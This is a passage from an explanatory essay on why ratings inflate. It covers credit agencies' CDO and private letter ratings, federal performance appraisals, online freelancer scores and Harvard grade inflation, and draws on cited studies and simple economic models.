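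The model also departed from the agency's published limits on default risk for each grade. Before April 2007, only 1.4% of AAA slices met the AAA limit, and more than nine in ten met only the limit for AA, the next grade down. Around that April, new deals began to match the published limits almost exactly, but the agency kept older deals on the looser standard in later reports. Griffin and Tang found no announcement of the change. They estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its published limits, the AAA slices would have averaged BBB, and the 916 deals would have been worth about $86 billion less.

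By the end of July 2009, only 36.9% of the AAA ratings were still AAA. Another 31.2% had fallen to CC, which is close to default, and 3.9% had fallen to D, the rating for default.

The adjustments do not explain all of this. CDOs built mostly from mortgage securities had the smallest adjustments, at 8.1 points, yet 78.6% of their AAA slices lost that rating, compared with 30% for CDOs built from loans, which had the largest adjustments, at 16 points. The housing crash, and model assumptions that did not allow for it, probably did more damage than generous adjustments.

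Direct evidence of intent is also thin. S&P's president told Congress in October 2008 that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, had found no sign that the agency compromised its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang accept that only a few embarrassing emails had been found among more than two million. But an agency can consistently inflate ratings across hundreds of deals without anyone writing down a decision to do so.

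### Shopping inflates honest ratings

A bank arranging a CDO had free access to the agencies' software, so it often knew the likely rating before it applied. If it disagreed with an agency, it could pay a small fee to end the contract and go elsewhere. Seeking several ratings and using only the most favourable is called rating shopping, and it inflates ratings even if every agency is honest.

Suppose each agency's rating equals the truth plus an independent random error, and the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of zero. Any single rating is right on average, but an issuer that collects two ratings and publishes the higher one selects for errors in its favor. The higher rating exceeds the average of the two by half the gap between them. The gap averages 2/√π, or 1.13, standard deviations (a measure of the typical size of an error), so the published rating exceeds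 the truth by 0.56 standard deviations on average. The highest of five ratings exceeds the truth by 1.16 standard deviations on average, and the highest of ten by 1.54.

The practical effect depends on how large the errors are. The table shows average inflation in notches, where a notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from A to A-minus.

| Standard deviation of each rating's error | Best of 2 | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
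|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of a notch | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| One notch | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 |
| Two notches | 1.13 | 2.33 | 3.08 |

Inflation is lower if the agencies share data or methods, because their errors then tend to be in the same direction. If the correlation between their errors is *r*, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − *r*), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

Skreta and Veldkamp use this reasoning to explain why issuers paid for ratings for thirty years before bias became a major concern. Agencies nearly agree about a simple corporate bond, so the issuer gains little by hiding a rating. It does better by publishing all of them, since investors pay more when they are less uncertain. Ratings of complicated securities differ more, and beyond some level of complexity the issuer gains by shopping for the best rating. Sales of one such security, CDOs built from structured finance,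 grew from under $10 billion in 2000 to nearly $200 billion in 2006. In the model, an issuer may prefer a more complex design because it brings a wider choice of ratings. Having more agencies makes the inflation worse, as the table's columns suggest.

Ratings shopping misleads only investors who don't know about it, because anyone who knows that an issuer collected five ratings and published the best can correct for it.

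Issuers of ordinary corporate bonds seem to shop for favourable ratings. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* estimates how favourably each agency tends to rate a given company, and finds that new bonds are more likely to carry ratings from agencies that tend to favour the issuer. The pattern is strongest for complex bonds and for bonds with a single rating. Issuers also often delay a less favourable rating until they have sold the bond. Bonds with ratings that are biased upwards are more likely to default, but investors allow for this by demanding higher yields.

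### Catering to match a rival

In rating catering, an agency loosens its standard to match a more lenient competitor because the issuer threatens to go elsewhere. The rating then no longer reflects the agency's own view.

In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2012) studied 2,790 CDOs and found that AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. If shopping had been the only problem with CDO ratings, the slices with one rating should have been riskier, since the bank may have hidden a worse rating from the other agency. Investors apparently thought they were, because they paid more for slices with two ratings. Few issuers had dropped an agency. About 85% of AAA CDO capital rated by one of the two was also rated by the other. Where both had rated a slice and at least one called it AAA, their ratings were identical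 for 96.3% of the capital.

The agencies disagreed about the risks, however. For 724 CDOs, both agencies' assumptions about the same pool were available. Their default probabilities differed by 30.3% on average, and their estimates of how much defaults would cluster differed by 57.6%. In the same model, these differences would have changed the AAA slice by 8.9% of the deal. Yet the two agencies typically approved AAA slices of the same size.

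The agencies narrowed the gap with adjustments outside their models. When Moody's assumptions allowed ten percentage points more of a CDO to be rated AAA than S&P's did, S&P added about four points to its own model's result. Moody's made similar adjustments when S&P's assumptions allowed more. After the crash, the agency that was initially more pessimistic about a CDO downgraded it further. This is the strongest evidence for catering, because it suggests that the original disagreement reflected real information, which the agencies set aside to match each other.

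The other studies that Griffin and colleagues review have mixed findings. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that asset-backed securities with only one rating were downgraded more often, which is consistent with shopping, although their data ended in January 2008, before most of the downgrades. Becker and Milbourn found that competition from Fitch led Moody's and S&P to inflate their corporate bond ratings, but found no support for shopping. Xia found that the quality of S&P's ratings improved when it faced competition from Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors. Competition seems to make ratings worse when agencies compete for issuers' business, but it may improve them when investors pay the rival agency.

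Outside scrutiny also affects ratings. A study by Fong and colleagues, cited in the same review, found that when a company loses one of the stock analysts who follow it, its credit rating rises by half a notch. Large companies have many analysts and a daily share price, while almost nobody outside the agencies was analysing CDOs. This may partly explain why the agencies did so much better at rating companies than CDOs, even though they charged for both in the same way.

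### When does an inflated rating pay?

Rating agencies defend the issuer-pays system by arguing that they have to protect their reputation, since a rating that nobody trusts is worth nothing to an issuer. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) models when concern for reputation fails to keep ratings honest. In the model, an agency studies a security and proposes a rating, and the issuer buys the rating only if it likes it. Sophisticated investors allow for the agency's motives, while others trust the rating. An agency that rates a bad security as good collects a fee now but risks losing future business if the security fails.

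In its simplest form, inflation pays when

fee > chance of exposure × value of the reputation lost

Suppose an agency can earn $1 million by approving a bad security but would lose $40 million in future profit if investors caught it (the figures are invented). With a 5% chance of exposure, the expected loss is $2 million, so the agency does better by rating honestly. If the chance falls to 2% and nothing else changes, the expected loss is $0.8 million, and the agency does better by inflating the rating.

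During a boom, an agency is less likely to be caught inflating a rating, because bad securities seldom fail while prices are rising and borrowers can refinance. The agency can also charge more for a high rating, because more investors take ratings at face value, which makes a high rating worth more to the issuer. Bolton and colleagues therefore expect agencies to understate risk more in booms, when investors most need the warning, than in recessions.

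The CDO data only partly fit this. At the agency Griffin and Tang studied, the adjustments were lowest in 2003 and 2004, then grew every year and reached 18.2 points in 2007. But mortgage markets were already in trouble early that year, so under the model we would expect the agency to be more cautious by then. The agency started to apply its published default standard in April 2007, yet the adjustments on new deals stayed as large as before.

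In Bolton and colleagues' model, two competing agencies serve investors worse than a single agency with the same rating policy, because issuers can shop between them. They propose that issuers pay before they know the rating, so that the fee for that rating doesn't depend on its being good, and that agencies disclose every rating they produce, so that bad ones can't be hidden. An agency that hopes for the same client's next deal would still have a reason to please that client.

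### Ratings that the public never sees

In 2026 the argument about inflated credit ratings is mostly about American life insurers. An agency shares a private letter rating only with whoever pays for it and perhaps a few selected investors, so outsiders can't compare it with other opinions or check it against the record. Insurers say they use these ratings to keep sensitive information confidential. Their holdings of privately rated debt grew from $46 billion in 2018 to about $481 billion in 2025, or 12% of their rated credit portfolio.

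Most of these ratings come from Egan-Jones, Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA) and Morningstar DBRS, which are much smaller than Moody's or S&P. Institutional Investor, citing International Monetary Fund figures, reports that specialised firms rated about 7,000 private securities in 2023, up from roughly 2,000 in 2019, while the three largest agencies stayed at about 1,000.

In May 2026, Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School published *Rating Without Market Discipline*, a study of insurers' holdings. It found that a privately rated bond was about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as a publicly rated bond with the same grade, according to The Royal Gazette's article *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*. The difference amounts to two to three notches, so a private BBB, which counts as investment grade (the safer part of the scale),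 carried about the same risk as a public BB-plus or BB, which are below investment grade. The privately rated bonds were also downgraded less often, though riskier bonds would be expected to have more downgrades. The researchers estimate that insurers would need about $4.5 billion more capital if the ratings matched the risk.

In June, KBRA published a rebuttal by three of its staff, Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026). They object that the study counted impairments, which are accounting write-downs that can happen without a default, and treated a loss of one dollar like a loss of millions. They also object that the researchers inferred the gap in notches from a small number of impairments and applied a two-notch downgrade to every privately rated bond. The strongest results came from bonds below investment grade, which make up only about 10% of the private letter portfolio. The data do not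 identify the agency behind each rating, so a few lenient raters could account for the whole gap. KBRA estimates that even if the study is right, the missing capital is about $4 billion, or 0.5% of the industry's total.

KBRA sells private letter ratings and has an obvious interest, but several of these points are sound. The objection about size is weaker, because insurers could absorb the losses even if the ratings were inaccurate. The losses also come from fairly calm years, and a recession would be a harder test.

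Drexler and Polacek (2026), in *Market Knows Best*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, address the first objection by counting bonds that insurers moved into the lowest regulatory category, which is for debt in or close to default. Among investment-grade bonds, 0.43% of those with private ratings defaulted per year, compared with 0.09% of those with public ratings. Below investment grade, the rates were almost the same (0.80% and 0.87%). The Chicago study therefore found the most inflation in safer bonds, while the Columbia study, by KBRA's reading, found the most in risky ones. The two studies used different measures of failure, and the Chicago result is based on only 64 defaults among privately rated issues. It is reasonable to conclude that private ratings were too high on average, but it is not yet clear which part of the scale was most inflated.

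### Default risk or a bond that is hard to sell?

Bond yields give an imperfect measure of rating inflation. If investors demand a higher yield on a privately rated bond than on a public one with the same grade, they presumably think it is riskier. Drexler and Polacek found that privately rated bonds yielded 1.26 percentage points more, after allowing for maturity, size and other features. That is about the difference in yield between a public A-minus and a public BBB-minus, so it looks like three notches of inflation.

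But investors also want compensation for bonds that are hard to sell, and a credit rating is supposed to measure only the risk of default. Drexler and Polacek therefore estimated the two risks separately. For default risk, they checked whether the bonds defaulted. Across the whole sample, privately rated bonds were 0.5 percentage points more likely to default than comparable public ones. This estimate is imprecise, but it equals roughly one notch and would explain a little over half a percentage point of yield. In the safer half of the sample, the difference was 1.3 percentage points, or about three notches.

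They measured the difficulty of selling by how far the price fell when insurers sold large amounts. Selling an entire issue raised the yield by nearly half a percentage point more if the rating was private. Together the two risks account for about four-fifths of the gap. Someone who relied on prices alone would have considerably overstated the inflation, although the secrecy of the ratings may be one reason the bonds are hard to sell.

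Buyers do not seem to have been fooled. Once Drexler and Polacek controlled for the price an insurer paid, a private rating no longer predicted extra defaults. The market had already priced in the risk that the rating left out. But the formula that sets insurers' required capital uses the rating rather than the price.

### Investors who wanted higher ratings

In the 1970s, S&P's ratings were lower while investors were paying for them. But private letter ratings inflated even though insurers, who are also investors, paid for them. What investors want from a rating depends on how they will use it. Someone deciding whether to buy a bond wants to know the risk, while an insurer that already understands the risk may want a grade that satisfies its regulator.

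Regulators require insurers to hold capital against each bond, and the amount depends on the bond's rating. A $100 million bond rated BBB requires about $1.5 million, less than half of what it would require at BB-plus. An insurer can use any capital it does not have to hold to pay its owners or to grow.

Drexler and Polacek used a change in these rules to test the motive. Until 2021, regulators sorted bonds into six broad categories, and many insurers bought the riskiest bonds in each category because those bonds paid more but required the same capital. The new rules have twenty categories. The capital charge for a BB-plus bond fell from 4.46% to 3.15% of its value, while the charge for a BB-minus bond rose from 4.46% to 6.02%. Some insurers therefore stood to lose much more than others, and they had known this since regulators announced the plan in 2017.

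Starting in 2018, large insurers facing the biggest increases in capital charges turned to private ratings more than other large insurers did. If confidentiality were the reason for private ratings, insurers should have taken them up at the same rate whether the change in charges helped or hurt them. The effect peaked in 2021 and had disappeared by 2025, after regulators began to demand a written rationale for each private rating. It never showed up clearly among small insurers, which may not have had the staff to plan so far ahead.

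Banks, like insurers, need less capital for loans with better ratings, so a lender may prefer an inflated rating. *Assessing the Quality of Bank Loan Ratings* (Gopalan, Gopalan and Koharki, 2019) found that loan ratings were biased upwards for borrowers about whom outsiders knew little, whose ratings an agency could most easily inflate. Those ratings also responded less when credit conditions changed.

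What happened to S&P's ratings in 1974 and to CDO ratings in the years before 2008 justifies more concern about issuers paying than the economists Cole and Cooley allow when they call much of the regulatory concern "a distraction". But making investors pay would not have helped with the insurers. Their regulators have instead taken the power to contest individual ratings, and Rodriguez (2026) reports in *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* that they are adding further checks.

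## Why do supervisors and customers rate almost everyone highly?

Supervisors aren't paid by the staff they rate, and customers earn nothing by giving a freelancer five stars, but both still give mostly high ratings. *Federal Workforce* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, examined the 2013 ratings of about 1.2 million permanent federal employees below the senior executive level. About 99% were rated "fully successful" or better. Of the 71% rated on a five-level scale, 74% received one of the top two ratings, "exceeds fully successful" or "outstanding". Senior staff were rated highest, with 78% of those in pay grades 13 to 15 receiving one of the top two ratings, compared with 67% in grades 9 to 12.

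The newest official figures are a little lower. *Performance Appraisal for General Schedule, Prevailing Rate, and Certain Other Employees* (2026), a rule proposed by the federal Office of Personnel Management, reports that 42.7% of staff on the five-grade scale were rated outstanding in the 2024 financial year and another 21.7% were rated one grade below. From 2022 to 2024, only 0.5% were rated below fully successful. The two reports don't cover exactly the same staff, but they show no sign that federal ratings are still rising. However, almost all ratings fall in the top three grades, so each can convey at most about 1.6 bits of information, roughly as much as a rating on a three-grade scale that raters use evenly.

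High ratings alone don't prove leniency, because "fully successful" means that someone does the job, and most people who keep a job can do it. The public's low trust in government, which OPM contrasts with the ratings, is weak evidence of leniency because that trust depends on politicians at least as much as on how well clerks work. OPM's staff survey is better evidence, since only 47% of federal employees agreed in 2024 that their work unit recognised differences in performance in a meaningful way.

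*(Not) Managing Performance* (Kupor, 2025), written by OPM's director, describes the agency's own ratings. The share of its senior executives with the top grade fell from 63% to 21% in one year, after OPM announced a cap on high grades that would start the following year. Turnover may explain some of the drop, but the raters more likely changed their standard. The figures can't show which year's standard was right. Kupor also found staff who earned the top grade under their written objectives while their part of the organisation missed its own. Nobody had reviewed some of those objectives for ten years. In such cases the supervisor may be marking accurately against a standard that is too easy.

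Comparable figures from private companies are old. Golman and Bhatia (2012), in *Performance Evaluation Inflation and Compression*, cite a 1992 review in which 60 to 70% of employees were in the top two of five grades. Merck, the drug company, used thirteen grades in the 1980s, but managers still put the vast majority of staff in the top five, and over 70% of those staff were in just three of those five.

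### What a low mark costs the rater

Under the federal rules that OPM set out to change in 2026, the lowest grade triggered a mandatory review, and employees could file a grievance over a rating. Both rules protect staff from unfair marks, but they also mean that supervisors have to defend low marks and rarely high ones. Kupor writes that if a case goes as far as dismissal, paperwork and depositions can tie up managers for far too long. OPM also blames inflated ratings on supervisors who want to avoid confrontation or whose own managers don't support them, according to FedManager's *Federal Employee Performance Ratings Get Major Overhaul Under New OPM Rule*.

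OPM's policy is to pay no annual bonus to its own staff who get a three out of five, so a manager who thinks someone did a decent year's work and deserves a small bonus has to give them a four. Kupor thinks this helps explain why OPM has so many fours and fives.

An accurate rating mostly benefits other people, such as the next department to consider the employee for promotion. A supervisor who gives a low rating has to keep working with someone who may resent it, and has to spend time gathering evidence that a higher rating would not have required.

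Bol (2011), in *The Determinants and Performance Effects of Managers' Performance Evaluation Biases*, found that managers gave more lenient ratings, with less spread between employees, when information about their staff was hard to gather and when they had strong relationships with them. The American Accounting Association's *Subjective Performance Evaluation and Forward-Looking Implications* summarises a study with a similar result from a workplace that limited how many people could get each grade. Employees who had worked with their supervisor for longer got higher ratings, while those much older or younger than their supervisor got lower ones. The higher ratings may be partly accurate, since good employees may stay longer with the same supervisor, but that would not explain the effect of age.

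A company can also give raters reasons not to be lenient. In *How calibration committees can mitigate performance evaluation bias*, Grabner, Künneke and Moers studied a firm where a committee reviews supervisors' ratings. Supervisors who inflated ratings got lower ratings themselves, and those who distinguished more clearly between their staff were more likely to be promoted.

### Inflation by a manager who wants to be accurate

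In Golman and Bhatia's model, managers want each rating to match the employee's true competence. But they can't observe competence exactly, and they feel worse about rating someone too low than too high. Those two conditions are enough to both inflate and compress ratings.

In their example, a manager called Alice has staff whose competence averages 50, with a standard deviation of 8. The performance she observes includes random error with a standard deviation of 6. Barry's performance looks like a 60 and Bob's like a 40. Some of that difference is probably luck, so Alice's best estimates of their competence are closer to the average. She should attribute 8² / (8² + 6²), or 64%, of the difference to competence, which gives 56.4 for Barry and 43.6 for Bob.

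Alice also thinks it is six times worse to underrate someone than to overrate them by the same amount. She therefore raises each rating until there is only a one-in-seven chance that it is still too low. At that point, the rating is six times as likely to be too high as too low, so raising it further would do more harm than good on average. With this much uncertainty, she adds 5.1 points to everyone's rating. The last row of the table uses the same formula with half as much random error.

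| | Barry | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Performance that Alice observes | 60 | 40 |
| Her best estimate of competence | 56.4 | 43.6 |
| Her rating | 61.5 | 48.7 |
| Her rating with half the error | 61.8 | 44.2 |

With better information, the manager would rate Barry about the same but Bob more than four points lower. Weak employees gain most from a manager's uncertainty, which fits Bol's finding that managers are more lenient when information is harder to gather.

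Alice's ratings still rank her own staff correctly, but they can mislead a company that compares them with another manager's ratings. A manager who considered both errors equally bad would give Barry 56.4, while Alice would give that same rating to someone whose performance looked like a 52.

Real supervisors differ a good deal in how generously they rate. Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange (2017), in *Supervisors and Performance Management Systems*, studied a Scandinavian service company where some supervisors gave high ratings whatever team they took over. *Supervisors and performance systems*, a summary of the research, reports that working for a supervisor one standard deviation more generous than average raised an employee's chance of getting one of the high ratings by 32%.

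### Can leniency be good management?

Golman and Bhatia predict that leniency eventually hurts the company. An employer who expects inflated ratings will tie pay to them less closely, so staff have less reason to work hard. Compression also weakens that incentive, because extra effort barely changes the rating.

Bol's data support the prediction about compression but not the one about leniency. Employees improved less under managers who compressed ratings, but those under lenient managers later performed better. Bol attributes this to employees seeing a generous rating as fair and trying harder, whereas the employees in Golman and Bhatia's model respond only to money. *Loss Averse Agents and Lenient Supervisors in Performance Appraisal* (Marchegiani, Reggiani and Rizzolli, 2016) links leniency to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more than an equal gain. If missing a deserved reward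 demotivates a good employee more than an undeserved reward motivates a poor one, a manager who can't always tell them apart has a reason to rate generously. Critics of OPM's plan to set target shares for each grade raise similar concerns about morale.

Lenient managers may also simply be better managers. Frederiksen and colleagues conclude that differences between supervisors come at least partly from real differences in ability, and high raters' teams tended to perform well. A researcher who measures leniency by how high a manager's ratings are could mistake good management for generosity. Bol's result is a correlation, so it doesn't show that a harsh manager would get more out of the team by raising everyone's marks. The case for leniency also seems weaker when everybody gets a high rating, because staff then have little reason to take it as praise.

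Even compressed appraisals can affect careers for years. Frederiksen and colleagues estimate that one year under a high-rating supervisor (at the 90th percentile) rather than a low-rating one (at the 10th) raises the present value of a typical worker's earnings by 6 to 12% of a year's salary. Workers may earn this money because high raters make them more productive, or the company may be paying them more only because their supervisor rates generously. The study suggests that higher productivity is at least part of the explanation, so the ratings do contain useful information, although some of it is about the supervisor.

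### Public and private scores from the same customers

Customers usually have a much weaker relationship with the people they rate, and many will never deal with them again. Filippas and colleagues studied an online labour market where employers hire freelancers for remote work such as programming and data entry. The average public score there rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, with nearly half of the increase in the first year. Nearly 30% of jobs scored below three stars in the early days, but almost none did by the end. Average scores also rose on the four other marketplaces the researchers could get data for, including a home-sharing site and a rival labour market.

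In April 2013 the platform also began asking employers privately whether they would hire the freelancer again for a similar project. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Of the employers who answered "definitely not", 28.4% gave four stars or more in public, and most of those gave more than 4.75. Almost no employers criticised a freelancer in public after praising them in private.

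To make honest ratings safer, the platform already had employers and freelancers rate each other without seeing the other's score, so neither could retaliate with a bad rating. But a freelancer could still complain, or ask for a good score before the job ended, and 20% of employers in a survey said they had felt pressure to be more positive. A similar measure had little effect at Airbnb, the home-rental site. When Airbnb started to reveal both sides' reviews at the same time, the share of five-star reviews fell by less than two percentage points, according to a study by Fradkin and colleagues that Filippas and colleagues cite.

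Employers' written comments show how far the standard moved. Filippas and colleagues found that employers who called a freelancer's work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015. They also matched 7,300 pairs of identical sentences from the two years, and the later ones came with scores 0.11 stars higher on average, about half of the total rise in scores over the period.

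### How four stars became a bad score

The discomfort of giving a low score can explain why scores are high, but not why they keep rising. Filippas and colleagues argue that a given score does more harm as other scores rise. In early 2007 four stars was above average, so an employer could give it for decent work without hurting the freelancer. Some disappointed employers also gave four, to be kind or to avoid an argument, which raised the average. Future employers compared freelancers with this higher average, so those who received four stars began to lose work. An employer who thought the work was worth four stars then had to either harm a competent person or give five. Each five raised the average again and made four stars look worse. Between 2014 and 2016, only about 9% of jobs received four stars or less.

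The researchers also set this out as a formal model, in which employers can give only a good or a bad mark. Suppose that half of freelancers do 90% of their jobs well, the other half do 50% of them well, and a job done well is worth $100 (the numbers are invented). If every employer is honest, a freelancer whose last mark was good can expect about $76 for the next job, and one whose last mark was bad can expect $57. A bad mark therefore costs the freelancer $19. The employer feels part of that loss, through guilt or through the freelancer's complaints, and will lie if

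share of the loss that the employer feels × freelancer's loss > value the employer puts on telling the truth

An employer who feels a tenth of the freelancer's loss from a bad mark will lie unless honesty is worth more than $1.90 to them. But a good mark becomes less impressive as more employers lie. If nearly all of them lied, a good mark would be worth only about $70, and a bad mark would cost the freelancer about $13 instead of $19. Employers therefore have less reason to lie as lying spreads, so the model predicts that good marks will rise quickly and then level off, as they did on the platform.

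This differs from the verbal explanation, in which the same score becomes more harmful over time. In the model, a bad mark always means the work was bad, and there is no middle mark that can turn from a compliment into a warning. The model explains why employers start to lie and why the rise slows, but the argument about four stars requires a scale with more grades.

New raters can learn the norm from the people around them. *Inflation in Reputation Systems?*, a study of reviewers in a platform's community, found that newcomers who had not yet socialised there were less likely to inflate their ratings. But on the labour market, even employers rating their first freelancer gave higher scores in later years. They may have picked up the norm from the scores on freelancers' profiles before they rated anyone.

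### What happened when private scores became visible

In March 2015 the platform announced that it would use the private scores, by then on a scale from 0 to 10, to calculate a new average for each freelancer's profile. It updated the average only after five new scores, so that freelancers couldn't tell which employer had given which score. Employers who feared only retaliation could therefore have stayed as candid as before.

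Private scores still rose, while the tone of the written comments hardly changed. In Filippas and colleagues' preferred estimate, the gap between the actual scores and those predicted from the comments widened by 0.07 points immediately and by another 0.011 points every month. At that rate, the average would reach the maximum in about seven years. It would probably take longer, because the public scores rose more slowly as they approached five stars.

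The researchers conclude that employers inflate scores largely because they don't want to damage a freelancer's prospects. Freelancers may also have started asking for good private scores once those scores mattered, which would also push scores up. In either case, hiding the rater's identity isn't enough to prevent inflation, because the score still affects the freelancer.

Scores for films and other products are lower and more spread out, and Filippas and colleagues suggest this is because a low score harms nobody in particular. When hotels on a travel site began to reply to bad reviews, fewer guests wrote them, although the hotels had not improved. The guests may have been embarrassed, or the replies may have reminded them that a person would read the review. Professional evaluators can have more at stake than a hotel guest, for instance if they need an AI developer's cooperation to do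 their work.

Higher scores would matter less if they still distinguished good freelancers from bad ones. Filippas and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between freelancers and how much was noise. Noise rose from 32% of the variation in 2007 to 70% in 2016, so a single score became a much poorer guide to the freelancer who received it. The calculation assumes that freelancers' abilities varied as much in 2016 as in 2007. If freelancers had become more alike, the share of noise would have risen even with honest scores.

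## Why do university grades rise when every teacher can see the problem?

At Harvard, A's made up 24% of all grades in 2005, 40.3% in 2015 and 60.2% in 2025, according to *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College* (Claybaugh, 2025), a report by the university's dean of undergraduate education. Nearly all the teachers who answered Claybaugh's survey were seriously concerned about grading, yet about half said they could not give students the grades they had earned.

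The Harvard philosopher Susanna Rinard (2026) reports in *I Voted for the Cap on A's* that the share of students getting A's in philosophy courses rose from 30% in 2015–16 to 66% in 2025–26. One of the biggest jumps, from 41% to 54%, came in 2020–21, when Harvard taught remotely, and grades did not come back down after classes returned to normal.

Other universities have less extreme figures. Half of letter grades at Williams College were A's in 2023–24, according to the Williams Record. *Easy A's, Less Pay* (Denning, Nesbit and colleagues, 2026) reports that average grades at American colleges have risen by 0.35 points on a four-point scale since the mid-1980s. But *Is the Sky Falling?* (2013) used four national samples and found that grades at four-year colleges generally fell in the decades after 1972. Both could be right if grades fell at first and rose later.

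### Did the students get better?

Harvard students seem to be working harder. In spring 2025 they reported working 6.30 hours a week outside class for each course, up from 5.55 ten years earlier. They may have earned some of the extra A's through this extra work, but Harvard has no fixed exam that would show how many.

In *Why Have College Completion Rates Increased?* (2022), Denning, Eide and colleagues studied a public liberal arts college where students sat identical exams in different years. Later students got higher grades than earlier students with the same exam results. The researchers also found that grade inflation explains most of the rise in American college graduation rates since 1990, and that changes in the students explain little or none of it.

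High schools show a similar pattern. In Los Angeles, the average grade rose from 2.25 to 2.45 between 2004 and 2013. Among students who scored more than three standard deviations above the mean on a state test, the average rose by 0.34. Those students had little room to improve, so Denning, Nesbit and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to easier grading.

A Harvard College faculty committee argues in *A proposal for updating grading policies* (2026) that better students would not justify more A's, because the student handbook reserves the A for "extraordinary distinction". If everyone improves, the standard for extraordinary work should rise too.

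### What the grades no longer show

Two-thirds of Harvard's letter grades are now A's, and almost 85% are A or A-minus. In 2025 a student needed an average of 3.989 out of 4 for the highest honours. Over 32 courses, a student with one A-minus (worth 3.67) and the rest A's just qualifies, but a second A-minus lowers the average to 3.979, which is too low. The committee thinks that differences this small mostly reflect chance. Harvard also has a prize for the graduate with the highest average, and the number of winners has risen sharply since 2010 because so many students tie.

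Students have responded by avoiding risk. "We are terrified of the A-," one told Claybaugh, and many pick courses that seem to guarantee an A instead of ones they would find more interesting. Four stars similarly became a bad score for freelancers.

Medical and law schools told Harvard that they now rely on admissions tests more than they would like, and one law school dean called the grades "almost useless". Others turn to informal contacts, which favours students who have connections. Nationally, 42% of employers screen applicants by grade average, down from 73% before the pandemic. Grade inflation may not be the only reason, since many employers now test skills directly.

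### Do easy grades harm students later?

Denning, Nesbit and colleagues measured how far each high-school teacher's grades exceeded what students' test scores and backgrounds would predict. Students of lenient teachers did slightly worse on the next year's tests and were less likely to finish high school or go to college. The researchers estimate that a teacher one standard deviation more lenient than average reduces the combined lifetime earnings of each year's students by $213,872.

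Leniency about who passes, by contrast, made students less likely to repeat a year and more likely to graduate, with little harm later on. A student who fails may have to retake the course or drop out, while an easy A mainly removes a reason to study. *Degrading the Grade* (Morrill, 2026) cites a study by Babcock in which students studied about half as long when the class expected an A as when it expected a C.

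Some of the harm linked to lenient grading may come from poor teaching, because lenient teachers in Los Angeles and Maryland also tended to be worse at raising test scores. When McKenzie and Allensworth compared equally effective teachers, in another study that Morrill cites, lenient grading slightly improved later outcomes. But at the US Naval Academy, which assigns students to teachers at random, Insler and colleagues found that students of lenient teachers did worse in follow-on courses. Weaker students therefore couldn't have sought out the easy graders, but the easy graders may still have taught less well. Easy high grades probably do some harm to learning, but the evidence doesn't support failing more people.

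### Strict teachers bear the cost alone

A Harvard teacher who starts giving fewer A's may lose students to easier courses. Enrolments matter because they bring teaching work for graduate students and can help a department win new posts. Stricter grading makes a Harvard A mean more, but one teacher can change only one of the roughly 32 grades on a student's transcript. Economists call this a collective-action problem because everyone would gain if all teachers became stricter together, but any teacher who goes first loses.

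Teachers also worry about student evaluations, which Harvard made compulsory in 2008 and which can affect promotion. The university's own analysis found that grades only weakly predict evaluation scores, and that workload doesn't predict them at all. But Morrill cites a study by Warnick, Light and Yim in which evaluations were about three times as strongly correlated with a teacher's leniency as with how much students learned. The link at Harvard may look weak because almost every course gives high grades, which leaves little variation to compare. The analysis also can't show what would happen to a teacher who suddenly halved the number of A's. Teachers who fear bad evaluations will inflate grades even if the fear is mistaken.

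Claybaugh's October 2025 report urged teachers to review their grading, and the share of A's fell to 53.4% that autumn (Bilger, 2026, *Harvard gives fewer As after report exposed massive grade inflation*). So persuasion can work somewhat, although the share in philosophy still rose over the full year. Alisha Holland, a committee member, told colleagues that such appeals often have small and temporary effects, and that junior staff, women and minorities know best the drawbacks of tightening grades alone (Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences, 2026, *FAS Faculty Meeting (March 3, 2026)*). In May 2026 the faculty voted to cap A's.

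Grades also rise for reasons other than competition. Harvard had spent a decade asking teachers to be considerate of struggling students, and many responded with easier grades. Some also replaced exams with frequent small assignments, which turned out to reward effort more than mastery. These teachers might have become more lenient even if their colleagues had not.

Morrill thinks critics are worrying about the wrong number. Employers can get used to a higher average, as shoppers get used to higher prices, but they can't correct for teachers who disagree about what an A means. In spring 2025, one teacher of introductory microeconomics at North Carolina State University gave A's to 17% of the class, while another gave them to more than 80%. In Morrill's model, every teacher knows the best share of A's but departs from it:

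share of A's = best share + private bias ÷ restraint

The bias is positive for a teacher who wants good evaluations or more students, and negative for one who prefers a small class. Restraint is how much the teacher cares about grading properly, minus the effort saved by grading carelessly. If lenient and harsh teachers balance out, the department's average looks right even though hardly anyone grades correctly.

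This is a good reason to look beyond the average. But grades, unlike prices, have a maximum, and at Harvard 73% of enrolments are already in courses where the median grade is an A.

### How leniency spreads between universities

Yang and Yip (2003) argue in *An Economic Theory of Grade Inflation* that a university helps its weak students get better jobs by giving them good grades, but ignores that this makes good grades worth less. Some evidence suggests that strict institutions put their own students at a disadvantage. *Assessments in Education* describes research finding that grade inflation at some Swedish upper secondary schools came at the expense of high achievers at stricter ones.

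*A Signaling Theory of Grade Inflation* (Chan, Li and Suen, 2005) shows that a university can benefit from inflating grades even when employers understand its incentive to do so. Employers can discount the grades of a university they know is lenient, but when they see many A's, they can't tell whether the class was strong or the grading was easy.

In an invented example, a university has 100 students a year, of whom 60 are good in a strong year and 30 in a weak one. One year in three is strong. A good student is worth $100,000 to an employer and a mediocre one $50,000. If employers expected honest grades, they would pay $100,000 for every student with an A. The university could then give 60 A's in a weak year and get 30 mediocre students twice what they are worth. Employers know this, so they pay less for each A student when the university gives 60 A's.

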